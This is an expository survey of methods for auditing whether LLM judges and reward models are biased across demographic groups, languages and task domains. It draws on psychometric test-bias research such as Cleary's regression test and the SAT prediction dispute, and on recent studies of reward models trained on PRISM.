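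Range restriction arises when the cases with a known criterion cover only part of the range of scores. Employers, for example, have performance ratings only for the people they hired. A developer might collect human marks only for answers that the grader scored highly. If scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.70 with human marks, the correlation among answers with above-average scores is only 0.51. If people had marked every answer in another domain, an auditor who compared the two correlations would report differential validity even though the grader worked equally well in both domains.

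Restriction can also make a slope difference look like an intercept difference, as Aguinis and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, group A's line was Y = 1 + 0.9X and group C's was Y = 3.5 + 0.5X. If people mark only answers with scores of 8 or more, A's line is higher throughout that range, by 0.7 points at a score of 8 and 1.5 at a score of 10. The slope test may well fail to detect the difference over such a short range, and the developer may conclude that the grader is simply too generous to group C. Subtracting a constant from all of C's scores would then harm C's low-scoring answers, which A's line already underpredicts.

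### Omitted predictors

An intercept difference can also come from a variable that affects the criterion but isn't in the equation. Polo and colleagues found that people rated long answers higher than an LLM judge's score alone would predict. Suppose that, at the same judge score, ratings rise by half a point per 100 words, and Hindi answers average 80 words longer than English ones. The regression test would show an intercept 0.4 points higher for Hindi even if language itself had no effect on the ratings.

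Adding length to the equation would remove the gap and help a developer understand why the judge underpredicts ratings of Hindi answers. But if the developer applies one pass mark to the judge's raw scores, Hindi answers are still at a 0.4-point disadvantage, which the adjusted analysis hides. An audit of a threshold should therefore report the gap both with and without length as a predictor.

Omitted predictors can also change slopes if they are more strongly related to quality in one group than in the other. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest several that might do this in college admissions, including extra tutoring for students from underrepresented groups and differences in the difficulty of students' chosen courses. They map these causes onto the equations but don't measure how much each contributes.

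### Slope differences that the test misses

Estimating a slope precisely takes far more data than estimating an average. Aguinis and colleagues simulated 3,185,000 combinations of conditions such as sample size, reliability and the share of people in the minority group, and drew 5,000 samples for each. On average, the test detected true slope differences 56% of the time, and the estimated effect was about 16% of its true size. The test overestimated intercept differences by an average of 69%.

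Those averages depend on which conditions a simulation includes, so the results for conditions typical of mental ability tests are more informative. In those conditions, the test detected a slope difference 14% of the time when the difference accounted for 1% of the variation in performance, and only 39% of the time when it accounted for 4%.

Even large studies can have too little statistical power to detect a slope difference. In 1999, Maria Rotundo and Paul Sackett compared scores on a US government aptitude test with supervisors' ratings of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, and detected no difference in slope between the groups. They thought the sample was large enough to detect a small one. Aguinis and colleagues put the chance of detecting a difference of the size observed at 10%, using assumed values for the reliability of the ratings and the degree of range restriction. Raising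 it to 80% would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers and much more reliable ratings.

Unlike these researchers, someone auditing a grader can choose which cases people label. Suppose the true slopes are 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both languages, and human marks scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 0.75. With 400 English answers and 100 Swahili ones, the slope test has a 66% chance of detecting the difference. Splitting the same 500 labels equally raises that to 85%. If the slopes differ by only 0.1, even the equal split has only a 32% chance of detecting it.

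A nonsignificant result should therefore come with a confidence interval. In the audit with 400 and 100 answers, the 95% interval would extend about 0.16 on either side of the estimated slope difference. Even if the estimate were zero, the true difference could be large enough to matter.

### The dispute over admissions and hiring tests

By 2010, most industrial psychologists believed that tests of mental ability either showed no bias against minority groups or overpredicted their performance, and that slopes rarely differed between groups. Aguinis and colleagues argued that flawed methods could have produced this pattern. Unreliable scores create an apparent intercept difference in favour of the group with the lower average, while small samples hide slope differences. Their simulation is a strong argument that the old evidence was weaker than people thought, but it can't show that real tests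 have slope differences, because the researchers built those differences into the simulated data.

Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson of the College Board, which owns the SAT, replied in 2013 with real admissions data on more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Mattern and Patterson reported, based on plots of the regression lines, that the usual predictors consistently overpredicted Black students' college grades, as older studies had found.

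A dataset of this size largely answers the objection about small samples, but not the one about unreliability, because the artefact that unreliability produces doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The overprediction could be a consistent finding in American colleges and still be little evidence of whether the SAT treats equally able students equally.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce reanalysed the College Board data in 2016 and found that the differences between groups varied from college to college by more than sampling error, range restriction and other artefacts could explain. Jeffrey Dahlke and Paul Sackett disagreed in 2022, concluding from a new measure of the size of prediction gaps that bias was small and consisted of overprediction for underrepresented groups. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a gap can be small on average and still vary between colleges.

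Aguinis and Culpepper returned to the data in 2023 with 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students, divided into 247 groups by college and year of entry. The predictor combined high school grades with three SAT sections. For each group, they compared an equation with one common line, one with separate intercepts, and one with separate intercepts and slopes. They used the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well an equation would predict new data and includes a penalty for each extra term. The third equation did best in all 247 groups and in all 264 comparisons of Latinx and White students.

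The criterion doesn't measure the size or direction of a difference. The paper reports no average gap in grades, so a reader can't tell whether the slope differences would change many admissions decisions. The equations also use observed scores, so measurement error in them could by itself make separate intercepts fit better than a common line.

It is odd that the fullest equation came out best in all 247 groups. An average group had about 120 Black and 1,230 White students. Suppose the true slopes were 0.50 and 0.78, the largest difference in the paper's simulation. With that simulation's level of noise, separate slopes would improve the criterion in about 93% of groups of that size, which leaves about 17 of the 247 where they would not. Either the slope differences were even larger in almost every group, or something about the calculation favoured the fullest equation.

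A study by Culpepper and colleagues (2019), which Aguinis and Culpepper summarise, is more useful for separating the explanations because it modelled measurement error directly. Once error was modelled, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant, so unreliability was part of the explanation, but most of the differences remained. Culpepper and colleagues also rejected measurement invariance for the SAT mathematics section in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and White students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying ability. If that estimate is right, an exam can understate a group's ability in mathematics while the admissions formula overpredicts the group's grades, a combination that Millsap's result allows.

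In *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary* (2010), Adam Meade and Scott Tonidandel argued that psychologists relied too much on the regression test. In their view, differential prediction and measurement bias are separate questions, and Cleary's test addresses only the first. Unequal regression lines can come from the exam, the criterion or omitted predictors, so they don't establish that the exam is biased.

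The argument is convincing as a way to diagnose a biased exam. But a university admits students using observed scores, errors included, so it still needs to know what those scores predict. Aguinis and Culpepper defend the importance of differential prediction, but they also say that Cleary's method needs more investigation because it assumes error-free scores. They recommend examining measurement and prediction together. Someone auditing a grader could do the same by running the regression on real answers and separately testing whether the grader gives equal scores to answers of equal quality.

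### Scales that run out

The top or bottom of a rating scale can create a false slope difference. Suppose an LLM judge scores answers from two groups on a scale of 1 to 7, while people score the same answers from 1 to 5. For every answer in both groups, the human score equals the judge's score up to 5 and stays at 5 above that.

| Group | Judge's scores | Human marks | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
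| First | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 |
| Second | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 |

The regression test can find that one group's slope is half the other's even when the same score always corresponds to the same human mark. This happens when the better answers in the group with the lower slope have reached the top of the human scale, so their marks can't rise any further with the score. A plot of marks against scores would show the problem, because the two groups' points coincide wherever their scores overlap.

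One remedy is Tobit regression, which treats a mark at the limit as "at least this high" or "at least this low". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy, used it to check for ceilings in human survey answers. In one experiment, the scenarios increased the share of people who chose the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points across seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The two estimates agreed on a question where about 27% of people chose the top answer with or without the scenarios, but the effect there was close to zero. A weakness of Tobit is that it assumes the hidden attitudes beyond the limit follow a normal distribution.

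LLM judges can also create a floor by avoiding the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, compares treatment and control conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average score of 0.29, while the other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21. In one set of 24 planned comparisons, the first judge's scores produced 22 significant effects and the second's produced 12. For the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores under the first judge, the effects became negative under the second.

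The two judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so an auditor who wanted only the order could have used either. But the auditor's conclusion about whether the effect was larger for one model than for another would have depended on the judge.

However, researchers shouldn't assume that a ceiling explains an inconvenient result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which examines how earlier scores influence LLM judges, tested whether the top of a five-point scale explained why the judges' marks fell. Marks tended to fall more when they started near the top, but they also fell by an average of 0.23 points when they started elsewhere. Adjusted estimates showed almost no relation between the size of a shift and the distance from the ceiling. The paper concluded that the ceiling wasn't enough to explain the fall.

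### Does the format of the audit decide the result?

Some audits avoid the unreliability artefact by making quality equal. The auditor sends a model two copies of the same application with different names, one suggesting a Black applicant and the other a White one. Mean quality is then the same for both groups, so the formula (1 − r) × difference gives zero. Such an audit tests whether equal quality gets equal scores, not whether the scores predict performance equally well.

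The results may still depend on whether the auditor asks the model to rate cases individually or rank them together. In a 2026 benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests individually but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. If this happens generally, an auditor could make a model look biased in either direction by choosing the format.

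Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points, about half the published figure of 0.090, and rankings showed no detectable penalty.

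This null result is stronger for some comparisons than for others. In all three domains, the ratings data ruled out an advantage as large as the published one. For rankings, an extra 12,000 hiring entries showed that any penalty was at most 0.052 positions, below the largest published penalty of 0.067. In lending and triage, the study couldn't have ruled out a penalty of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, whereas the original audit made the models choose an order, and that requirement may have caused part of the published reversal.

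Forcing a model to rank identical applications lets irrelevant factors affect the order more. When ties were allowed, the models tied every set of applications that differed only in a name, but they also tied every set that differed only in a detail such as a hobby. Among applications of varying quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standard deviations, that was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the data were insufficient to establish that the true effect of being listed first was larger.

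Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced a false finding of their own when they tested different instructions. Applicants with Black names seemed to do 0.32 points worse when the wording changed, but the applications assigned to those names were weaker to begin with, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 against 3.39. When the comparison used the same applications for both groups, the effect fell to 0.01.

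They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but its estimates for planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 weren't distinguishable from zero. An auditor of a grader can do the same by subtracting a known amount from one group's scores and rerunning the analysis. If the regression test can't detect a planted half-point penalty, its failure to detect one in the original scores isn't evidence that none exists.

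## Whose judgement is the grader supposed to predict?

The regression test assumes that the criterion is correct, which can mislead in two ways. The people who supply the criterion may share the grader's bias, in which case the test will not detect it. Groups of people may also want different things, so that no single criterion is right for all of them.

### When people share the grader's bias

Suppose teachers take *h* points off essays with non-native phrasing, beyond anything the phrasing deserves, and a grader takes off *g* points. If an essay deserves a mark of T, the teacher's mark is Y = T − *h* and the grader's score is X = T − *g*. Substituting one into the other gives

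Y = X + (*g* − *h*)

For all other essays, Y = X. The intercept difference is therefore only the gap between the two penalties.

| Teachers' penalty | Grader's penalty | Intercept difference | How the grader looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Unbiased |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | Too lenient by a point |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Too strict by half a point |

The second automated grader fails the test because its scores don't reflect the teachers' prejudice. Retraining it to pass would add that prejudice.

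Shared bias is likely because developers often train a grader on the same kind of judgements that they later use to check it. PRISM, a dataset that many of the studies below use, records how about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from 21 language models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on it. The best predictor of whether the reward models ranked a pair correctly was which language model had written a response. The reward models also favoured the language models in much the same order as the participants did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Their accuracy on held-out choices would look just as good whether the participants had good reasons for that order or were swayed by a familiar style.

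An auditor who suspects a shared bias needs evidence beyond the original marks. One group of teachers could mark the essays as written while another marks versions with corrected phrasing and the same arguments. The average difference between their marks estimates *h*, provided the exam isn't meant to test phrasing. Researchers use similar pairs of texts to test reward models on dialects of English.

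### When groups prefer different answers

Suppose a user asks how to handle a family quarrel, and a chatbot offers a blunt answer and a tactful one. The blunt answer is preferred by 80% of people in group 1 but only 30% in group 2. Group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons.

Across both groups, 65% of comparisons favour the blunt answer (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%). A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these data gives the blunt answer a reward 0.62 higher than the tactful one, since ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. It predicts a 65% preference for the blunt answer in both groups, but the actual rates are 80% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. No single ranking of the two answers can match more than 65% of all choices, whereas a separate ranking for each group would match 77%. If group 2 had supplied 70% of the comparisons, the reward model would have favoured the tactful answer, so which group's preference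 it follows depends on whom the developer recruits.

Here the regression test can detect a difference, but more training on the same pooled data won't remove it. The highest possible accuracy also differs between the groups. A grader that used each group's own ranking would reach 80% in group 1 but only 70% in group 2, whose members disagree more among themselves. Lower accuracy for one group can therefore result from disagreement within that group rather than from a grader that predicts its preferences less well.

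People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions, and sometimes as much as 90. The search kept only gaps of 15 points or more, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. If they are more common in one group, the grader will be less accurate for that group.

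### Whose opinions do reward models match?

One way to study whom a grader represents is to treat its scores as answers to an opinion survey. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did this with seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. The main comparison used OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the US, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle also turned PRISM into multiple-choice questions and compared the reward models' answers with those of its respondents.

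For each question, the reward model scores every answer option *c*. A softmax then turns the rewards into shares that add up to 1:

share of *c* = exp r(q, *c*) / sum of exp r(q, *c*′) over all options *c*′

The result is the model's "opinion distribution", which Elle compared with the shares of people who chose each option. Alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions as a fraction of the largest possible distance, averaged over questions. For ordered options, such as "agree" to "disagree", the distance is the amount of probability that has to move to make the distributions match, multiplied by how many steps it moves. For PRISM, whose options have no order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores how far apart options are.

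If three ordered options get rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If 50%, 30% and 20% of a group chose those options, the distance between the two distributions is 0.275 out of a possible 2, and the alignment is 0.86.

Alignment with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B model. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of demographic group. On OpinionQA, though, the reward models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 between their rankings (1 would mean identical rankings). Agreement was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and almost absent for citizenship, at 0.05. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. But in a standard test for stereotypes, UltraRM and LLM-Blender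 preferred the stereotyped sentences, while several others showed no clear preference.

A weakness of the alignment metric is that a reward model with similar rewards for all the options will match any divided group fairly well. In the example above, a model that gave all three options the same reward would have an alignment of 0.85, almost as high as the model that ranked them correctly. Several models like this will all align best with the most divided groups, which could explain part of the consistency between models. Three of the seven models also come from the same project, so they aren't independent.

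Elle then tried to steer the reward models towards a group by adding a short biography to the prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. Most models matched the groups better without any of these. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. The main experiments used one question format, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

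A reward model can match a group's opinions without predicting which responses its members would prefer. A person who opposes gun control may still prefer an answer that explains both sides to one that simply agrees with them. Because alignment compares whole distributions rather than individual choices, an alignment of 0.93 doesn't mean that the reward model picks the preferred response 93% of the time.

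*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a task closer to grading. In the study, 23 open LLM judges rated how intimate, offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale, and their rating distributions were compared with those of 971 human raters. Judges trained to follow instructions were more similar to White raters than to Black raters by an average of 0.047, equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the ratings one step along the scale. Judges were also closest to college-educated raters, but their similarity to men and to women differed by less than 0.01.

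Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for a text might come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters per group, and the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-trained judges. The education result conflicts with Elle's, but the two studies tested different kinds of grader on different tasks, answering a survey and rating a comment.

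Demographic prompts failed here too. Asking instruction-trained judges to rate as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black raters, especially for offensiveness. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a prompt to rate as a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The judges' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that these groups take offence more easily.

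### How accurately do graders predict each group's choices?

A direct test takes pairs of responses that members of a group have compared and counts how often the grader picks the one they preferred. Guessing would score 50%. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for two existing reward models and PRISM participants from seven countries.

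| Country | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 63.4% |

For Mexico, both reward models were barely better than guessing. The ranking of the other countries differs a good deal between the models, with South Africa first for one and fourth for the other. Oh and colleagues left out the US and the UK because they treated them as the majority, so the table can't show whether the reward models favour those countries. They also tested on only 15% of each country's participants. A country with 40 participants would contribute six people, and a few unusual ones could account for a gap of several points.

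Further training on each country's own comparisons raised the OpenAssistant model's average from 58.6% to 62.1%, but Tülu 3's only from 62.6% to 62.9%. For Mexico, none of the training methods got Tülu 3 above 54%. Even the larger gain doesn't prove that the model learned national preferences, since training on PRISM conversations from any country might have helped. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) addresses this problem for individuals by predicting a person's held-out choices twice, once with a reward fitted to that person and once with a reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person. It counts only the difference in accuracy as a gain from personalisation. The same comparison would work with countries.

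Verhoeven and colleagues looked at education. They trained 25 reward models on PRISM and 25 on Community Alignment, a newer dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Each time they left out different users, then compared how well the models predicted a person's choices with and without that person's choices in the training data. On Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Language ability and choice of topic didn't seem to explain this. But almost all these users joined in a second wave of recruitment that sought less educated people, so any other difference between the waves could be responsible. On PRISM, user characteristics mattered much less.

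*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) comes closest to applying Cleary's test to preference data. Raj predicted PRISM participants' scores from a reward model's scores, fitting a line for each of 1,394 people rather than for each demographic group. Each line was pulled towards the average line, more strongly for people with few ratings. This cut the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from the intercepts, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, against 0.7% for the slopes. This means that people differ mainly in how generously they use the scale. Correcting for that doesn't change which of two answers the reward model ranks higher for a given person, so its accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%.

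Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the intercepts and slopes. Only the relation between gender and the intercept remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. No trait was detectably related to the slope, so there was no sign that the reward model tracked one group's scores more closely than another's. This is better evidence than the table of countries because it uses far more people. But some participants had only six ratings, which makes their individual slopes very uncertain. Broad regions can also hide differences between countries, and groups with equal slopes can still differ in taste.

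The data limit all these results. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries and lacks diversity of values. Oh and colleagues used only English data from PRISM, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel. Differences between groups that are small in PRISM may therefore be larger when people write in their own languages.

Differences between individuals are easier to find. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether graders can predict what a particular user wants. Gemini-3-Flash, the best general-purpose model, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. Together with Raj's results, this suggests that demographic groups may be a poor substitute for information about the person.

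Another approach is to compare average rewards between demographic groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences in all eight of the reward models it examined. But average rewards don't measure how well a reward model predicts a group's preferences, and they can differ simply because the prompts differ.

### Values that come from the base model

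Part of a reward model's judgement comes from its base model rather than its raters. The base model is the existing language model that developers usually start from, and it has already learned from a huge body of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word.

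Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words before any preference training.

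To rule out differences in the preference data, they trained reward models from both base models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It remained after 77,000 comparisons, and largely removing it took roughly 100,000. More data isn't always enough to close such gaps. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still differed after more than 630,000.

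Two developers could therefore hire the same raters, use the same data and still get graders that reward different values. The experiments measured scores for single words, not how accurately the graders predicted people's choices between full answers, so they don't show that Llama suits one population and Gemma another. But they are a reason for an auditor who finds a gap between groups to repeat the test with a different base model.

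### Hunter and Schmidt's three positions

Better data would show what each group prefers and how well a grader predicts it, but not which group's preferences the grader ought to follow. Psychologists faced the same problem with hiring tests. In *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias* (1976), John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that the competing statistical definitions of bias rest on three ethical positions that can't be reconciled:

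- Unqualified individualism: select the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction. If group membership improves it, the employer should use it.
- Qualified individualism: select on predicted performance, but never use group membership, even if it would make the predictions more accurate.
- Quotas: give each group a fair share of the places, even at some cost in predicted performance.

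The positions conflict in the earlier example of groups A and B, where the developer wanted answers with an expected human mark of at least 7. An unqualified individualist would keep the separate minimum scores, 6.7 for group A and 5.6 for group B. A qualified individualist would use the line fitted to both groups together and set a minimum of 6.4 for everyone. Someone who favours quotas would set whatever minimum scores gave each group its share. All three can accept the same regression results and still call the other two rules unfair.

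Cleary's definition fits the first position most naturally because it requires accurate predictions for each group, which separate regression lines can provide. Hunter and Schmidt treated some rival definitions as forms of quota. One was Thorndike's, under which each group's share of the places should match its share of the people who would succeed. *Bias in Selection*, an earlier report from the American College Testing Program, had also observed that each definition rests on different values. It proposed that people who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection in every group. The earlier essay example showed that a grader can meet that standard even when its "good" label is less likely to be correct for one group than for the other.

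We can use statistics to measure the errors each position leads to and whom they affect, but not to decide which position to take. Hunter and Schmidt, for example, could not agree with each other on a definition of fairness.

### Choosing a target for a grader

A single standard makes sense when the purpose of the score determines whose judgement is right. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the reader's background, and a developer may want a medical answer to be accurate even if some users would prefer a reassuring falsehood. The developer can then check the grader's errors in every group against the same standard. For the family quarrel, a single standard would give everyone the blunt answer or everyone the tactful one. A written rubric would make that choice visible, but its author's taste may be no more neutral than the majority's.

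Group-specific targets would raise agreement in that example from 65% to 77%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model of this kind, with components that specialise in demographic groups and predict individual raters' scores. The developer needs real ratings from each group, since the demographic prompts that Elle and Occhipinti and colleagues tried were not a substitute for them. The system also has to use a known or guessed group for each user, which a qualified individualist would reject outright. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide the views of its minorities.

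A grader trained to predict one group's judgement may still be pulled toward the common standard. Oh and colleagues worried that a reward model for one country might learn extreme preferences, so their method gives less weight to choices that contradict a general reward model. At their default setting, if the general model scores the rejected response 2 points higher than the chosen one, that choice counts only 14% (e⁻²) as much as a choice the general model agrees with. This may filter out careless ratings, but it will also reduce the weight of sincere preferences that differ sharply from the general model's.

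Raj's results favour targets for individuals instead. These targets avoid demographic labels but need data from each user. Raj's personal lines predicted scores less accurately than the common line when a person had given about three ratings, but more accurately from five ratings onward.

The remaining option is to report the disagreement. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups' ratings averaged 0.375 out of 1, but the men all chose middling ratings, while two of the women found the comment completely inoffensive and one found it very offensive. A grader can preserve this difference if it predicts each group's whole distribution of ratings rather than only the average.

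Estimating distributions takes many ratings of the same text. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, which is unusual for preference data. But even ten ratings give only a rough estimate. If a population is evenly split between two answers, ten randomly chosen people will divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Reporting disagreement also works better for evaluation than for training, because the usual training algorithms need one number for each response, and averaging over all the raters to get that number would again give everyone the blunt answer.

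## Are graders equally accurate across kinds of task?

Even after a developer has chosen whose judgement a grader should predict, the grader may predict it better for some kinds of task than for others. Most comparisons find large differences. Explaining them is harder, because low agreement in a domain can come from the grader, from harder cases, or from people who disagree among themselves about the right answer.

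### How much does agreement vary?

The broadest comparison comes from Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They had 11 language models repeat judgements that people had made in 20 datasets with over 70,000 items, using the people's original instructions where those were available. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's rank correlation for ratings. Where several people had judged each item, they also estimated how well one person matched the combined judgement of the group. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

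| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chat replies on set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, GPT-4o matched the combined human judgement more closely than an individual person did, which is possible because combining several people's judgements reduces noise. People agreed only slightly less on chat replies than on recipes, yet GPT-4o's correlation with human judgements was two-thirds lower. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that task difficulty, measured by human agreement, doesn't fully explain the variation between datasets.

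All six models in the main comparison had a negative kappa on the safety dataset. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to guardrails, because models often refused to answer and the researchers replaced invalid responses with random labels. But random labels agree with people at the chance rate, so they pull kappa towards zero but not below it. The negative values therefore suggest that the models disagreed with people systematically.

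All the models also correlated better with non-experts than with experts on rating tasks. Studies in medicine and law usually use expert labels, so a grader may look worse there partly because the standard is stricter. These models were from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher, but newer studies also find gaps between domains.

*DualEval* (2026), which proposes a way to rank language models, checked two reward models against people's choices between chatbot answers. A proprietary reward model picked the preferred answer for 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs but only 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. A public one did so for 70.8% of the mathematics pairs and 57.3% of the coding pairs. With 195 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from about 50% to 64%, so the public model may have been little better than guessing on code. The comparison left out ties. It also has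 no figure for how often two people chose the same answer, so the lower accuracy on code might be because people's preferences there are harder to predict.

Domain scores also depend on how a benchmark's designers pick the cases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has six domains. One tests whether a reward model detects answers that break a precise instruction, such as "avoid the letter u", and another tests whether it detects hallucinations. If a model does worse on one, the designers may just have picked harder cases for it.

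### Medicine, law and science

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across the 13 studies they compared on that measure. Agreement was lowest for deciding how closely biomedical terms correspond and highest for multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies, and correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. Judges agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 factual statements from hospital summaries, but on only 73% of judgements about mental-health counselling.

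This range is weak evidence about which medical fields suit LLM judges, because the studies used different judges, prompts, labels and experts. The term-matching task, for example, had four possible labels, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Results for a single judge are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but at 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

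The reference standard can affect a grader's measured accuracy as much as the task does. In another study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is a lenient standard, because a judge that matched each of three experts half the time, independently, would match at least one 88% of the time.

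*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal queries, divided into five levels. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each query, and a program or language model scored the answers against it. A person then checked each pair, and Huang and colleagues kept only those where the person agreed with the automatic preference. They also measured how often two people, judging independently, agreed on a small sample of pairs. The table shows results for two general models and for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a conventional reward model. The last column leaves out ties.

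| Level | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Skywork | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 91.8% | 93.0% | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Understanding | 228 | 81.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 77.8% |
| Analysis | 377 | 87.0% | 88.1% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Decision | 296 | 87.5% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 88.9% |
| Writing | 124 | 82.7% | 81.9% | 73.4% | 96.2% |

People agreed most about writing, which covers documents such as indictments and defence pleadings, but both general models were less accurate there than on knowledge. Unreliable labels probably don't explain that gap. But the human check covered only 5% of the pairs, or about 67 across all five levels, so one disagreement could move a level's figure by several points. The writing queries were also by far the longest, averaging about 27 times the length of the knowledge queries, and the models may have struggled more with length than with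 legal style.

LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, scored 83.5% on knowledge and 54.8% on writing. A developer who chose it for its legal knowledge would have a grader that is barely more accurate than guessing on legal documents.

Two smaller studies of European Court of Human Rights cases show how fragile expert validations can be. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with one legal expert on 30 documents and found mostly fair agreement, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, but it describes these figures as unreliable because the confidence intervals were so wide. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning occurred, yet their kappa was only 0.14 because one answer was so common. Comparing that kappa with one from medicine would wrongly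 suggest that these annotators rarely agreed.

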